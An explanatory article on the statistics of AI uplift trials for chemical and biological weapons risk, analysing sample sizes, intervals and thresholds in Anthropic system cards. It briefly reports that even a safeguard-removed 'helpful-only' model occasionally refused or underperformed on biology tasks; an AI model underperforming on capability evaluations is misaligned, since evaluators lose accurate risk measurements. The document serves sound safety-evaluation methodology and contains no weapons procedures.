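# Sample Sizes, Uncertainty Intervals and Statistical Power in AI Uplift Trials

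## What an uplift trial measures

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers split participants into two groups, called arms, and give only one group the model. The group without it is the control arm. Both groups do the same work, and the researchers compare the results. Developers of the most capable models run these trials because testing a model alone, for example with a multiple-choice exam, doesn't show whether people could use the model's knowledge. They report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and the decision to release it.

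Uplift is always relative to an alternative. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines uplift studies by their comparison with a "status quo", such as an internet search. Others use the term more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, the UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next. The word also implies an improvement, but a trial may find no improvement, or find that the model made people perform worse.

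### From recruitment to the system card

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a fairly typical trial in 2025. The task was to draft a plan for how a hypothetical attacker might acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 outlines the trial.

Anthropic began by contracting participants through two outside firms, in groups of 8–10. These participants stand in for the attackers the trial is meant to represent, whom nobody can recruit. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of these trials. They warn that students and professionals have different motives, incentives and constraints from real adversaries.

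Researchers should next assign participants to arms at random. If participants could choose their arm, the more motivated or skilled might choose the model, and their higher scores would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in everything except the model, including traits that nobody thought to measure. In a trial of twenty people, though, most of the strong participants can easily end up in the same arm by chance. Anthropic calls its trial "controlled" but does not say how it assigned people to groups.

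Participants then had up to two days to write their plans. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the model arm had the same plus Claude. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the control arm had internet access because the fair comparison is with the most easily accessible alternative. If the control arm had no resources, the measured uplift would include everything that a search engine already offers.

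*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that participants in the control arm can still get AI help, because search engines now include AI output and participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours. If that help is useful, it raises the control arm's scores and makes the measured uplift too small.

Claude was tested with its safeguards removed, in what developers call a "helpful-only" version. The public version refuses many requests about weapons, so a trial of it would measure a mix of refusals and ability. Anthropic wanted to know the most that the model could contribute, which is also what matters if someone gets around the safeguards. Removing the refusals does not always work completely. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that even the helpful-only version occasionally refused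 or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

The consultancy Deloitte graded the finished plans against a rubric covering the key steps of the task. Researchers can keep graders from knowing which arm a plan came from, but they can hardly hide the model from the participants using it. Paskov and colleagues explain that some of the measured effect may therefore come from what participants expect AI to do for them.

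The last step is to compare the arms. The control arm averaged 25% of the available marks, and the arm with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The system card reports this as an uplift of "2.53×", a figure based on two days of work by a handful of people. Anthropic judged the result too close to the level of concern to rule that level out.

### Outcomes and effect measures

In a hypothetical trial, ten people in each arm write one plan each, and graders score each plan out of 100. The graders also count critical failures, which are errors that would each make the whole plan fail.

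| | Control arm | Model arm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 30, 35, 45, 50, 60 | 15, 25, 30, 40, 45, 45, 55, 60, 65, 70 |
| Mean score | 30 | 45 |
| Critical failures, all plans together | 24 | 12 |
| Plans with no critical failure | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The table has three types of outcome: a rubric score, which gives partial credit; a count of critical failures, which are fatal errors remaining in the plan; and success or failure, where success here means having no critical failures. A plan can earn most of the rubric's marks and still count as a failure because of one fatal error. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the average score more than doubled with Claude Opus 4, yet every participant had at least one critical failure.

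There are also several ways to express the effect:

- The difference is one mean minus the other: 45 − 30 = 15 points.
- The uplift ratio is the mean with the model divided by the mean without it: 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5.
- The risk ratio compares shares of people who succeed: 40% ÷ 20% = 2. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness.
- The odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures: (4 ÷ 6) ÷ (2 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.7.

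The same twenty people therefore yield a "1.5×", a "2×" and a "2.7×", so readers need to know which one a developer has reported. The odds ratio, 2.7, misleads most easily, because participants with the model were only twice as likely to succeed. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. The uplift ratio depends heavily on the control arm's average. A gain of 15 points gives an uplift ratio of 2.5 if the control arm averages 10, but 1.25 if it averages 60.

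### How far chance could explain the result

The model arm did better by 15 points. Whether it would do so again with twenty other people depends on how much individuals differ, which the standard deviation measures. To calculate it for each arm, we square each score's distance from the arm's mean, add up the squares, divide by the number of people in the arm minus one, and take the square root. In the invented trial, the squared distances add up to 2,900 in each arm, so the standard deviation is √(2,900 ÷ 9), or about 18 points.

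The standard error describes how far an estimate would typically move if someone repeated the whole trial. For the mean of one arm, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which here is 18 ÷ √10, or about 5.7 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people. The standard error of the difference between the arms is √(5.7² + 5.7²), or about 8 points, so the estimated difference of 15 points is imprecise.

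A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the estimate and its standard error. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. With groups this small, the interval extends about 2.1 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from −2 to 32 points. The invented data are therefore compatible with a model that more than doubles the control arm's mean of 30, and with one that has no effect or slightly hinders participants.

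The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model made no difference. For the 15-point gap, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so a system card would report this one as "no statistically significant uplift". The 0.08 does not mean there is an 8% chance that the model makes no difference, because the calculation already assumes that it makes none.

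### False positives, false negatives and power

A trial can find a significant effect when the model has none, which is a false positive, or miss an effect that exists, which is a false negative. The conventional 0.05 threshold sets the chance of a false positive at 5% when the model has no effect. The chance of a false negative isn't fixed in this way, because it depends on the size of the true effect, the spread of the scores and the number of people in the trial.

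Statistical power is the probability that the trial detects an effect of a given size. Suppose the model truly raises the mean score by 15 points, from 30 to 45. With ten people per arm and a standard deviation of 18, only about 42% of trials would reach significance, so more than half would miss the effect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the trial would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. Here it is about 24 points, which would raise the mean to 54.

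For a given sample size, a stricter significance threshold makes false positives less likely but false negatives more likely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's impact, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. At that threshold, the invented trial's power to detect a 15-point effect falls from 42% to about 13%.

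Whether the exchange is a good one depends on what a positive result means. In a drug trial, it means that the drug works, and a false positive leads to patients receiving a useless medicine. The usual design, with its 5% chance of a false positive and 20% chance of a false negative, suits drug trials. In a safety test, a positive result is a warning that the model may be dangerous. A false positive then leads a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily, which does real harm, some of it to legitimate science. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to the version with looser biology safeguards. A false negative leads the developer to release a model that helps people build weapons, without adequate safeguards.

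Anthropic places such attacks among low-probability, high-impact scenarios, and argues that a virus could spread far beyond its first target. This is a reason to treat a false negative as worse than a false positive, since a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction after a larger trial but nobody can undo an epidemic. That judgement is weaker if very few people could act on the model's help, or if the safeguards block a great deal of useful research. It also doesn't justify treating every noisy result as a sign of danger. But if false negatives are worse, a trial designed to keep false positives rare and too small to keep false negatives rare has the wrong priorities.

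### From a result to a release decision

Developers use thresholds to base decisions on trial results. For the 2025 trial, Anthropic judged that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less, the rule-out threshold, would keep risk acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70, well under the rule-out threshold, and Anthropic released it with its ordinary safeguards. Claude Opus 4 was also under the threshold, at 2.53, but Anthropic released it with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

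Anthropic was cautious because its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, then permitted release with ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A ratio of 2.53 is hard to describe as far from a limit of 2.8. The decision also rested on other evidence. Biosecurity specialists had found substantially increased risk in parts of the task, and automated tests had shown improvement. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

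Three labels from Anthropic's policy recur in the system cards:

- ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, was the level of safeguards required once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- CB-1 is the present threshold for significant help to such people with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
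- CB-2 is the threshold at which a model could replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to novel weapons of that kind.

Anthropic no longer waits for a trial to prove that a model has reached CB-1. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to know with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, and treats the model as though it does. The resulting protections include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the capability frontier, where a trial is unlikely to change the assessment.

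The open decision is therefore now whether a model reaches CB-2, whose definition Anthropic (2026) revised in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1 and below CB-2. Two months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asked Anthropic to state what higher number would have changed its answer.

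## Group sizes and intervals in published system cards

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven companies by the uplift trials they had run. It listed only Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. However, OpenAI had reported a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants in January 2024, and Meta had described uplift tests with human participants in its Llama 3 paper in July 2024. A company may also run a trial without publishing the results. The comparison doesn't cover Amazon or anything the seven companies have published since.

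Anthropic has continued to publish trials, though many of the later ones have no control arm. The table lists nine trials and team exercises from its system cards.

| Model and date | Task | People or teams | Result | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Weapons acquisition plan | Groups of 8–10, including an internet-only control | Uplift ratios of 2.53 (Opus 4) and 1.70 (Sonnet 4) | Stronger safeguards for Opus 4 only |
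| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Virology protocol | 10 with the model, 11 controls | Mean of 5.6 critical failures with the model | Comparison point for later models |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Virology protocol | 10 with Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview, 6 internet-only controls | Means of 6.6 (Opus 4.6) and 4.3 (Mythos Preview); "significantly better" than control for Mythos Preview, no test named in the text | Short of the benchmark for notable capability |
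| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Catastrophic scenario | 10 people with the model, no control arm described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | In line with earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Chemical weapons scenario | 7 with the model, 3 internet-only controls | "Significant uplift"; no scores, interval or test in the text | Non-experts benefited |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Catastrophic scenario | 5 teams of three, all with the model | No plan free of critical gaps | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, by the teams' own account |
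| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Crop-protection research | 3 specialist and 3 generalist teams, all with the model | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Strongest sign of CB-2 ability in any single test |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, late summer 2026 | Crop-protection research | 2 specialist and 3 generalist teams, all with the model | Specialists marginally ahead | Generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise |
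| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Two research exercises | 16 people per exercise | No feasibility score above 3 out of 10 | Below CB-2 |

The last row comes from passages of the Mythos 5.2 card that Mowshowitz quotes. They also include an estimate that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for the equivalent work with Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has a section on a creative biology uplift trial, which Anthropic lists separately from its virology protocol evaluation.

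Some cards cover models that were not Anthropic's most capable at release. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier, and it reached a similar view of Claude Opus 5. The company now allows itself to skip uplift trials for models of this kind.

Four rows of the table describe a control arm, and no arm in those four trials has more than 12 people. The text of the cards for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 gives no confidence interval or named statistical test for any of the human trials. Two of the controlled trials show what a reader can and cannot calculate from the published numbers.

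### The virology protocol trials

Anthropic first ran a virology uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5, as a test for ASL-4, the safety level above ASL-3. For the version in the Mythos Preview card, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence had to write a complete protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure that was already published. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric, which included 18 places where an error would make the whole procedure fail, so a protocol could have from 0 to 18 of these critical failures.

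Under Anthropic's benchmark, the model's performance would be notable if the people using it averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, a tenth of the maximum. Six people worked with the internet alone, ten with Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve with Claude Mythos Preview. Each had 16 hours to work.

The Mythos Preview arm averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 arm averaged 6.6. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a participant, and these averaged 4.0. The biologists may therefore have added little to what the model could produce alone. But five runs of one model measure how much its output varies from run to run, so they can't be counted as five more participants.

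Anthropic writes that people with Mythos Preview did better "on average" than people with Opus 4.6, and "significantly better" than the control arm. The change of wording suggests that somebody ran a statistical test on the second comparison, but Anthropic doesn't name a test or give the control arm's mean in the text. "Significantly" could also just mean "a lot", as it does in the same card's definition of CB-1 as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic training.

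A control arm of six could have produced a statistically significant result. With six people in the control arm and twelve in the other, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 1.06 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 failures, the control arm would have needed to average about 7 failures out of 18 to reach significance, which is plausible on a task this hard.

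The figure of 2.5 is a cautious guess, with some support from the card. Anthropic reports that the best protocol from the Mythos Preview arm had two critical failures and that all but two participants had at least four. If the scores are whole numbers, these facts and the mean of 4.3 imply a standard deviation in that arm between about 0.9 and 2.5. A value near the top of that range would require one participant to have done far worse than all the others.

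With the widest spread, a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the mean is 2.5 ÷ √12, or about 0.7 failures, and the 95% interval for the average runs from about 2.7 to 5.9. The benchmark of 1.8 is well below that interval, so twelve people were enough to show that biologists like these, working under these conditions, would not on average have reached the level that Anthropic had called notable.

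The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is less certain. A gap of 2.3 failures between arms of twelve and ten is statistically significant if the standard deviation in both is about 2.5 or less. The Mythos Preview arm meets that condition, but the text gives too little detail about the spread of the Opus 4.6 scores to tell whether that arm does too.

### Why the newer Opus model scored worse

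People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those using its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, so the newer model appeared to help less.

Chance alone could easily produce that gap of one critical failure. The best Opus 4.6 protocol had two failures, 4.6 fewer than the average for its arm, so the arm's standard deviation must be at least 1.6. Even if, unrealistically, all ten people with Opus 4.5 had the same score, a t-test on the gap would give a p-value of at least about 0.07, and any spread in their scores would raise it. If both arms had a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 1.3 fewer failures with Opus 4.6 to 3.3 more.

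So the two results don't establish that Opus 4.6 was worse, or that it was no better. The newer model could have helped somewhat more but been tested with a group of ten who happened to do poorly.

As Anthropic points out, the Opus 4.5 groups could also spread their 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. The extra day gave people more time to rest and to notice mistakes, which might have prevented one critical failure or none. Its effect can't be separated from the model's because everyone using the same model had the same number of days. This problem is called confounding, and recruiting a hundred people for each arm would reduce the role of chance without fixing it.

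The two arms may also differ in whether the model could refuse requests. Anthropic labels the Mythos Preview arm "h-only", meaning that participants used the helpful-only version, but does not label the Opus 4.6 arm this way. If the Opus 4.6 participants had a version that could refuse, some of their failures might reflect refusals, which would also make Mythos Preview look better by comparison. Stating which version each arm used would resolve the question.

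Chance requires the fewest assumptions of the three explanations. The number of days may plausibly have contributed. A real decline in the model's ability is also possible, but nothing in the trial specifically supports it.

### Control groups from earlier trials

Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 means comparing people from two separate trials. The same problem arises when a developer reuses a control arm from one model's trial for the next model. Developers may be tempted to do this because a control participant costs as much as any other and seems to add no information about the new model. Medical researchers call such groups historical controls and treat them with suspicion.

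Random assignment only balances people in the same draw. A group from six months earlier may have had a different recruiter, rate of pay or set of instructions. The graders may have become stricter, and the same rubric may produce different marks.

The AI help built into search engines is growing, so an internet-only control arm today may have more of it than one from a year ago. If a developer compares a new model with an old control arm, the measured uplift will be too large because it includes any gains from search engines since then. Uplift can also be underestimated. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A control arm recruited in 2026 may do better than people could with those tools, which would make the measured uplift too small.

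The card has two control arms for the virology task: the 11 people from the Opus 4.5 trial and the six internet-only participants. It rightly keeps them apart, because the number of days differed. Merging them would have cut the standard error of the control mean by about 40%, but it would have mixed two sets of conditions. It is unclear from the text when the six took part. Opus 4.6 came out in February and Mythos Preview in April, so the six may have worked alongside users of either model, or some alongside each.

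Two control arms allow a partial correction. If the six had the same three days as the people with Opus 4.6, we could subtract each control arm's mean from the mean of its own model arm and compare the two differences. Anything that affected both arms of a trial equally, such as an extra day or a stricter grader, would cancel out.

This correction makes the estimate less precise, because it uses four uncertain means instead of two. With a standard deviation of 2.5 in every arm, the 95% interval for the gap between the Opus models would extend 3.4 failures on either side of the estimate, up from 2.3. The correction also assumes that the extra day helps people equally with or without a model. Running the arms at the same time avoids both problems.

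### The chemical trial of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic reported a still smaller controlled trial two months after Mythos Preview. Ten PhD chemists worked independently on a scenario involving a chemical agent, seven with Claude Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. Anthropic calls the chemists non-experts, presumably because they had no background in chemical weapons. Outside specialists graded the results.

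The card reports that overall uplift "clustered at moderate" and that participants felt the model had substituted for expertise they lacked. Anthropic also writes that the model gave "significant uplift" over the control group, and concludes that even non-experts benefited. The text gives no mean for either arm, no individual scores, no uncertainty interval and no statistical test. The description of the trial doesn't mention random assignment.

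A comparison of seven chemists who had the model with three controls can produce a statistically significant result, but only if the two groups' results barely overlap. If the ten chemists are ranked from worst to best, the three controls can occupy 120 different sets of places. If the model made no difference and chance decided who got it, all 120 would be equally likely, so the probability that the controls take the bottom three places is 1 in 120. A two-sided test also counts the case in which they take the top three, so the p-value for either result is 2 in 120, or 1.7%.

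The result stays significant only if the scores deviate very little from that pattern. There are 21 possible pairings of a chemist who had the model with one who didn't. If the chemist with the model scores higher in 20 of them, the p-value is 3.3%. At 19 it is 6.7%, which is not significant. So if "significant" has its statistical meaning, and the graders used a test of this kind, nearly everyone with the model must have outscored nearly everyone without it. That would be a striking finding, and worth a sentence in the card. If the word only means "considerable", readers can't judge how much of the difference came from the model and how much from which chemists happened to be in the control arm.

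That second possibility is serious because there are only three controls. On Anthropic's 0-to-4 uplift scale, replacing one control participant who scores 0 with one who scores 3 raises the arm's average by one point. Three scores are also too few to usefully estimate how much scores vary among chemists working without the model.

The main limitation is that the trial had only ten participants. Splitting them seven to three instead of five to five widened the 95% interval slightly, from about 1.5 to about 1.6 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Anthropic had a reason not to move two people to the control arm, because the trial participants also reported on the model's weaknesses.

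The scoring scale is also a problem. Anthropic had graders assess the trial on the same uplift rubric as its other exercises with experts. In the Mythos Preview card, a score of 0 on that rubric means nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web search, and a score of 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The rubric describes how much a model contributed, but control participants had no model, so it's hard to see what their scores would mean unless graders rated the quality of the finished work regardless of its origin. An outcome that applies to both arms in the same way, such as the count of critical failures in the virology trial, avoids this problem.

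The release decision did not rest on this trial alone. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 after weighing expert reviews, team exercises and automated tests, and described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. When a decision draws on several kinds of evidence, a vague result from one small trial does less damage, but it also contributes less.

### When people work in teams

The chemists worked alone, so each was a separate observation. In several other rows of the table, people worked in teams, and each team submitted one piece of work. The team is then the unit of analysis, meaning that each team counts as one observation in the standard error. The scenario trial for Mythos 5 involved 15 people but produced five plans, so its sample size is five.

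Teammates' results aren't independent, because a good idea or a mistake affects all three members. Giving each member the team's score and entering 15 numbers into a t-test would count every plan three times. This would shrink the standard error by a factor of about √3 without adding any information.

There are intermediate cases, in which people discuss a task together but write their own plans. A standard formula gives the number of independent participants that such a group is worth:

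effective number = people ÷ (1 + (team size − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams rather than within them. For 15 people in teams of three, the effective sample size is 15 when ρ is 0, because teams make no difference to scores. It falls to 7.5 when ρ is 0.5 and to 5, the number of teams, when ρ is 1.

The same correction applies to what participants say afterwards. In the two exercises for Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 people in one and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. Those passages also refer to teams. People who have worked together for 16 hours tend to agree about how it went, so their answers are weaker evidence than the same number of answers from people who worked separately. The answers are also guesses, because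 all these participants had the model. A control arm would measure how people do without it.

Anthropic usually describes the team structure clearly. The Mythos 5 card gives the number of teams, their size and each member's role, and it compares teams with teams. The main risk is that others will count participants instead of teams when they summarise the results. A trial with "sixteen participants" sounds larger than one with "seven chemists and three controls", but if the 16 worked in pairs, they produced only eight pieces of work to grade.

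### What the cards disclose

The calculations above are possible only because Anthropic published the numbers behind them. The Mythos Preview card gives the size of every arm in the virology trial, the hours allowed, the best result, the number of possible failures and the benchmark. It also reports the difference in days, which is the most obvious objection to the card's comparison. A developer that published only "no significant uplift", or nothing at all, would be harder to criticise but would tell the public less.

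The cards also disclose that participants often use an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, because trials take weeks and a release can't always wait for them. The results may therefore be slightly wrong for the released version, and an uncertainty interval would not capture that error. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the two versions on automated tests and found similar capabilities. For Mythos 5, Anthropic says in a footnote that it made no direct comparison but expects the versions to be broadly similar.

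Anthropic does publish intervals for other kinds of tests, such as the 95% bootstrap intervals for two of the automated biology tests in the Mythos 5.1 card. To make one, a computer draws a new sample at random from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean. It does this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of those means. Developers could do the same with people's scores, but with only three or six people, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, and an interval based on the t-distribution is safer.

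For its expert reviews, the same card plots each reviewer's rating as a dot, which is often more useful than an interval when the group is very small. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 a 3 on the uplift scale, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. Their average would be 2, which none of them gave and which would hide their disagreement.

This level of disclosure lets outsiders object to the sample size itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model is unlikely to cross the CB-2 threshold. But it objects that the decision relies too heavily on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry, and urges Anthropic to recruit more. It also recommends giving an outside assessor access to all the non-public data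 behind the decision. For the virology trial, publishing only the critical-failure count for each of the 28 participants would let any reader calculate the missing intervals.

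## Uncertainty around an uplift ratio

Anthropic published a "±" figure with every average score in its trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and it had set numerical limits for the uplift ratio. Readers can therefore estimate a 95% confidence interval for each ratio and check whether it stays within the limits, which isn't possible for most of Anthropic's later trials.

| Arm | Average score | Uplift ratio |
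|---|---|---|
| Internet only (control) | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Dividing the rounded averages gives 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably calculated its ratios before rounding. The calculations below assume nine people in each arm, because Anthropic gives the arm sizes only as 8–10. They also assume that both models share one control arm, because Anthropic reports only one.

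### The limits of 2.8 and 5

The rule-out threshold of 2.8 and the upper limit of 5 date from the February 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model. Anthropic derived them for a "real-world" trial, then applied similar limits to written plans, which it considers a much weaker proxy. A real attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence, so a given uplift ratio for written plans should correspond to a smaller uplift in practice. The limits are therefore cautious if the model helps more with the plan than with the rest of the work.

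Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the limit of 5 or the rule-out threshold of 2.8. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times the control average of 25% would be 125%. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic doesn't give their range. If 100% is the maximum, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4, so no model could have reached the limit. The rule-out threshold corresponds to an average of 70%, only seven percentage points above Opus 4's average.

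Anthropic also gave an alternative upper limit, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8". This probably means an average score of 80%, because Anthropic had committed in advance, for the Sonnet 3.7 trial, to treating an 80% average in the model arm as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. It is very unlikely to mean a gap of 80 points between the arms, because with a control average of 25% and a maximum score of 100%, the gap could be at most 75 points.

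### What "±" could mean

The symbol has three common meanings, and they imply very different amounts of uncertainty about the control arm's mean:

- If 13 is the standard deviation, the standard error of the mean is 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points.
- If 13 is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, often called the margin of error, the standard error is 13 ÷ 1.96, or 6.6 points.
- If 13 is the standard error itself, the mean is three times as uncertain as it would be if 13 were the standard deviation.

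Anthropic does not define "±" in its description of the trial or in the caption of the accompanying figure. The card's changelog lists revisions in July and September 2025, but none to the trial. When Anthropic reused the figure in a post that September, it again did not explain any error bars. A risk report Anthropic published in February 2026 repeats the scores and still does not define "±".

### An interval for a ratio

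The usual way to calculate an interval for a ratio is to take natural logarithms, which turn division into subtraction: ln(63 ÷ 25) = ln 63 − ln 25. A small error in a mean changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by the mean, so an error of one point in a mean of 25 changes the logarithm by about 1 ÷ 25, or 0.04. The standard error of the logarithm is therefore approximately the mean's relative standard error, which is its standard error divided by the mean.

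The arms contain different people, so their errors are independent and the squares add up. For an uplift ratio R:

SE(ln R)² ≈ (SE of model mean ÷ model mean)² + (SE of control mean ÷ control mean)²

If "±" is a standard deviation, the relative standard errors are 4.33 ÷ 63 = 0.069 for Opus 4 and 4.33 ÷ 25 = 0.173 for the control arm. Their squares add up to 0.0348, and the square root of that is 0.186. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.366, and reversing the logarithm gives a factor of 1.44. The interval runs from 2.53 ÷ 1.44 to 2.53 × 1.44, or about 1.8 to 3.6.

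The control arm contributes 86% of the squared uncertainty in the ratio, because an error of 4.3 points is a much larger fraction of the control average of 25% than of the Opus 4 average of 63%. If one of the nine control participants had scored 23 points lower, the control average would have been about 22.4% and the ratio would have reached 2.8. For the Opus 4 arm to raise the ratio that much, its participants would have needed a combined 63 extra points.

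The same calculation for both models and all three meanings gives these intervals:

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 (ratio 2.53) | Sonnet 4 (ratio 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, all three intervals include 2.8, so Anthropic was right that it couldn't rule out the level of concern, whatever "±" means. If "±" is a standard deviation and the true ratio were exactly 2.8, about 29% of trials this size would produce a ratio of 2.53 or less.

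Whether the trial shows that Sonnet 4 is below the rule-out threshold depends on the meaning of "±", which is not defined. Sonnet 4's upper bound is 2.5 if "±" is a standard deviation and 3.0 if it is a 95% half-width.

### Which meaning fits the scores

The 13 points are unlikely to be a standard error, because the control group's scores would have to be very spread out. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39. Six scores of zero and three of 75% would average 25% and have a standard deviation of only 37.5, so the real scores would have to be even more extreme. Unless the rubric allowed negative marks, at least one control participant, using only the internet, would have scored 79% or more, almost the average that Anthropic had associated with ASL-3 capabilities. Anthropic would surely have mentioned a control score that high.

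This is slightly surprising, because Anthropic's own *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) encourages researchers to report the standard error alongside each score. But that advice concerns automated tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, and whoever wrote up the trial may not have followed it.

Choosing between the other two meanings is harder. The same system card has a table of refusal tests with entries such as 98.43% ± 0.30%, and Anthropic describes one difference in it as "well within the margin of error". Each response in those tests is either harmless or harmful, so the standard deviation of individual results would be about 12 percentage points, and the "±" in that table must instead describe the uncertainty of the average. In the card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic also defines the error bars of a figure in a section on the model's reasoning as 95% confidence intervals.

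But a different team at Anthropic ran the refusal tests, and papers in biology and medicine often use "±" for the standard deviation when they describe a group of people. The Sonnet 3.7 trial weakly supports the same reading. Anthropic staff with the model averaged 57% ± 20%, and one of them scored 91%. If "±" is a standard deviation, that score is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is about what one would expect of the best score in a small group. The score would not be strange under the other meaning either. The published evidence doesn't settle which meaning is correct, and the figure caption doesn't define "±".

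### Whether Sonnet 4 clears the threshold

A developer checking a rule-out threshold only needs to know whether the true ratio might be too high, so it could reasonably use a one-sided bound. This puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. If "±" is a 95% half-width, the change lowers the upper bound for Sonnet 4 from 3.0 to 2.77, just under the threshold. Whether Sonnet 4 passes would then depend on the choice of bound, which is a good reason to choose before seeing the data.

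The trial gives firmer evidence that the two models differ. The Opus 4 average divided by the Sonnet 4 average is 1.5, and this ratio doesn't use the control arm, the main source of uncertainty. The 95% interval is 1.2 to 1.9 if "±" is a standard deviation and 1.1 to 2.1 if it is a half-width. On either reading, chance would not easily explain why people did better with Opus 4 than with Sonnet 4.

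The Sonnet 4 participants used an earlier snapshot of the model, a version saved partway through development. Anthropic says this snapshot was probably less capable than the released model. If so, the released model's true ratio is somewhat above 1.70, and therefore closer to 2.8. Anthropic planned more analysis and testing but didn't expect the results to change its decision.

### How the method changes the interval

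The intervals above multiply the standard errors by 1.96, which is correct when the standard errors are known exactly. With nine people per arm, they are only estimates, so the multiplier should come from the t-distribution, which gives a larger value. Here it is about 2.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from the nine control scores.

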